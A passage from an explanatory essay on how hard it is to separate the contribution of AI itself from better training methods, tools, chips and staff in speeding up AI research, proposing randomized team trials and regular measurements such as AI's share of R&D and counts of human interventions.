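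Separating reasoning from everything else that improved is just as hard. In April 2026, Epoch AI found strong evidence that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models. Those models started from a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast. But people invented the method used to train them, and a better training method can raise benchmark scores without AI doing any research.

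METR's earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, and by its end companies had been training models to reason for more than a year. The switch to reasoning models therefore doesn't fully explain the doubling after October 2025. In the same months, models also became better at using tools, harnesses improved, companies added chips and Anthropic hired more people. Each of these changes could have made the others more useful, so the total effect can't be divided neatly between them.

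A company could learn more by randomly assigning some research teams its newest model and others a year-old one, giving every team the same number of chips, and comparing their results after several months. This would separate the effect of better AI from that of extra compute. To test judgement separately, the company could let agents choose the experiments for half of the teams with the newest model. The teams with the older model would work more slowly for months, which may be why no company has published such a trial.

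Regular measurements would be cheaper. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI R&D done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how companies divide their compute. Tracking AI's share of the work and the division of compute would help to separate AI's contribution from that of chips. OpenAI's count of human interventions would be a useful addition, especially if it recorded the reason for each one, because an agent that stops for lack of a password needs different help from one that has spent three days on the wrong question.
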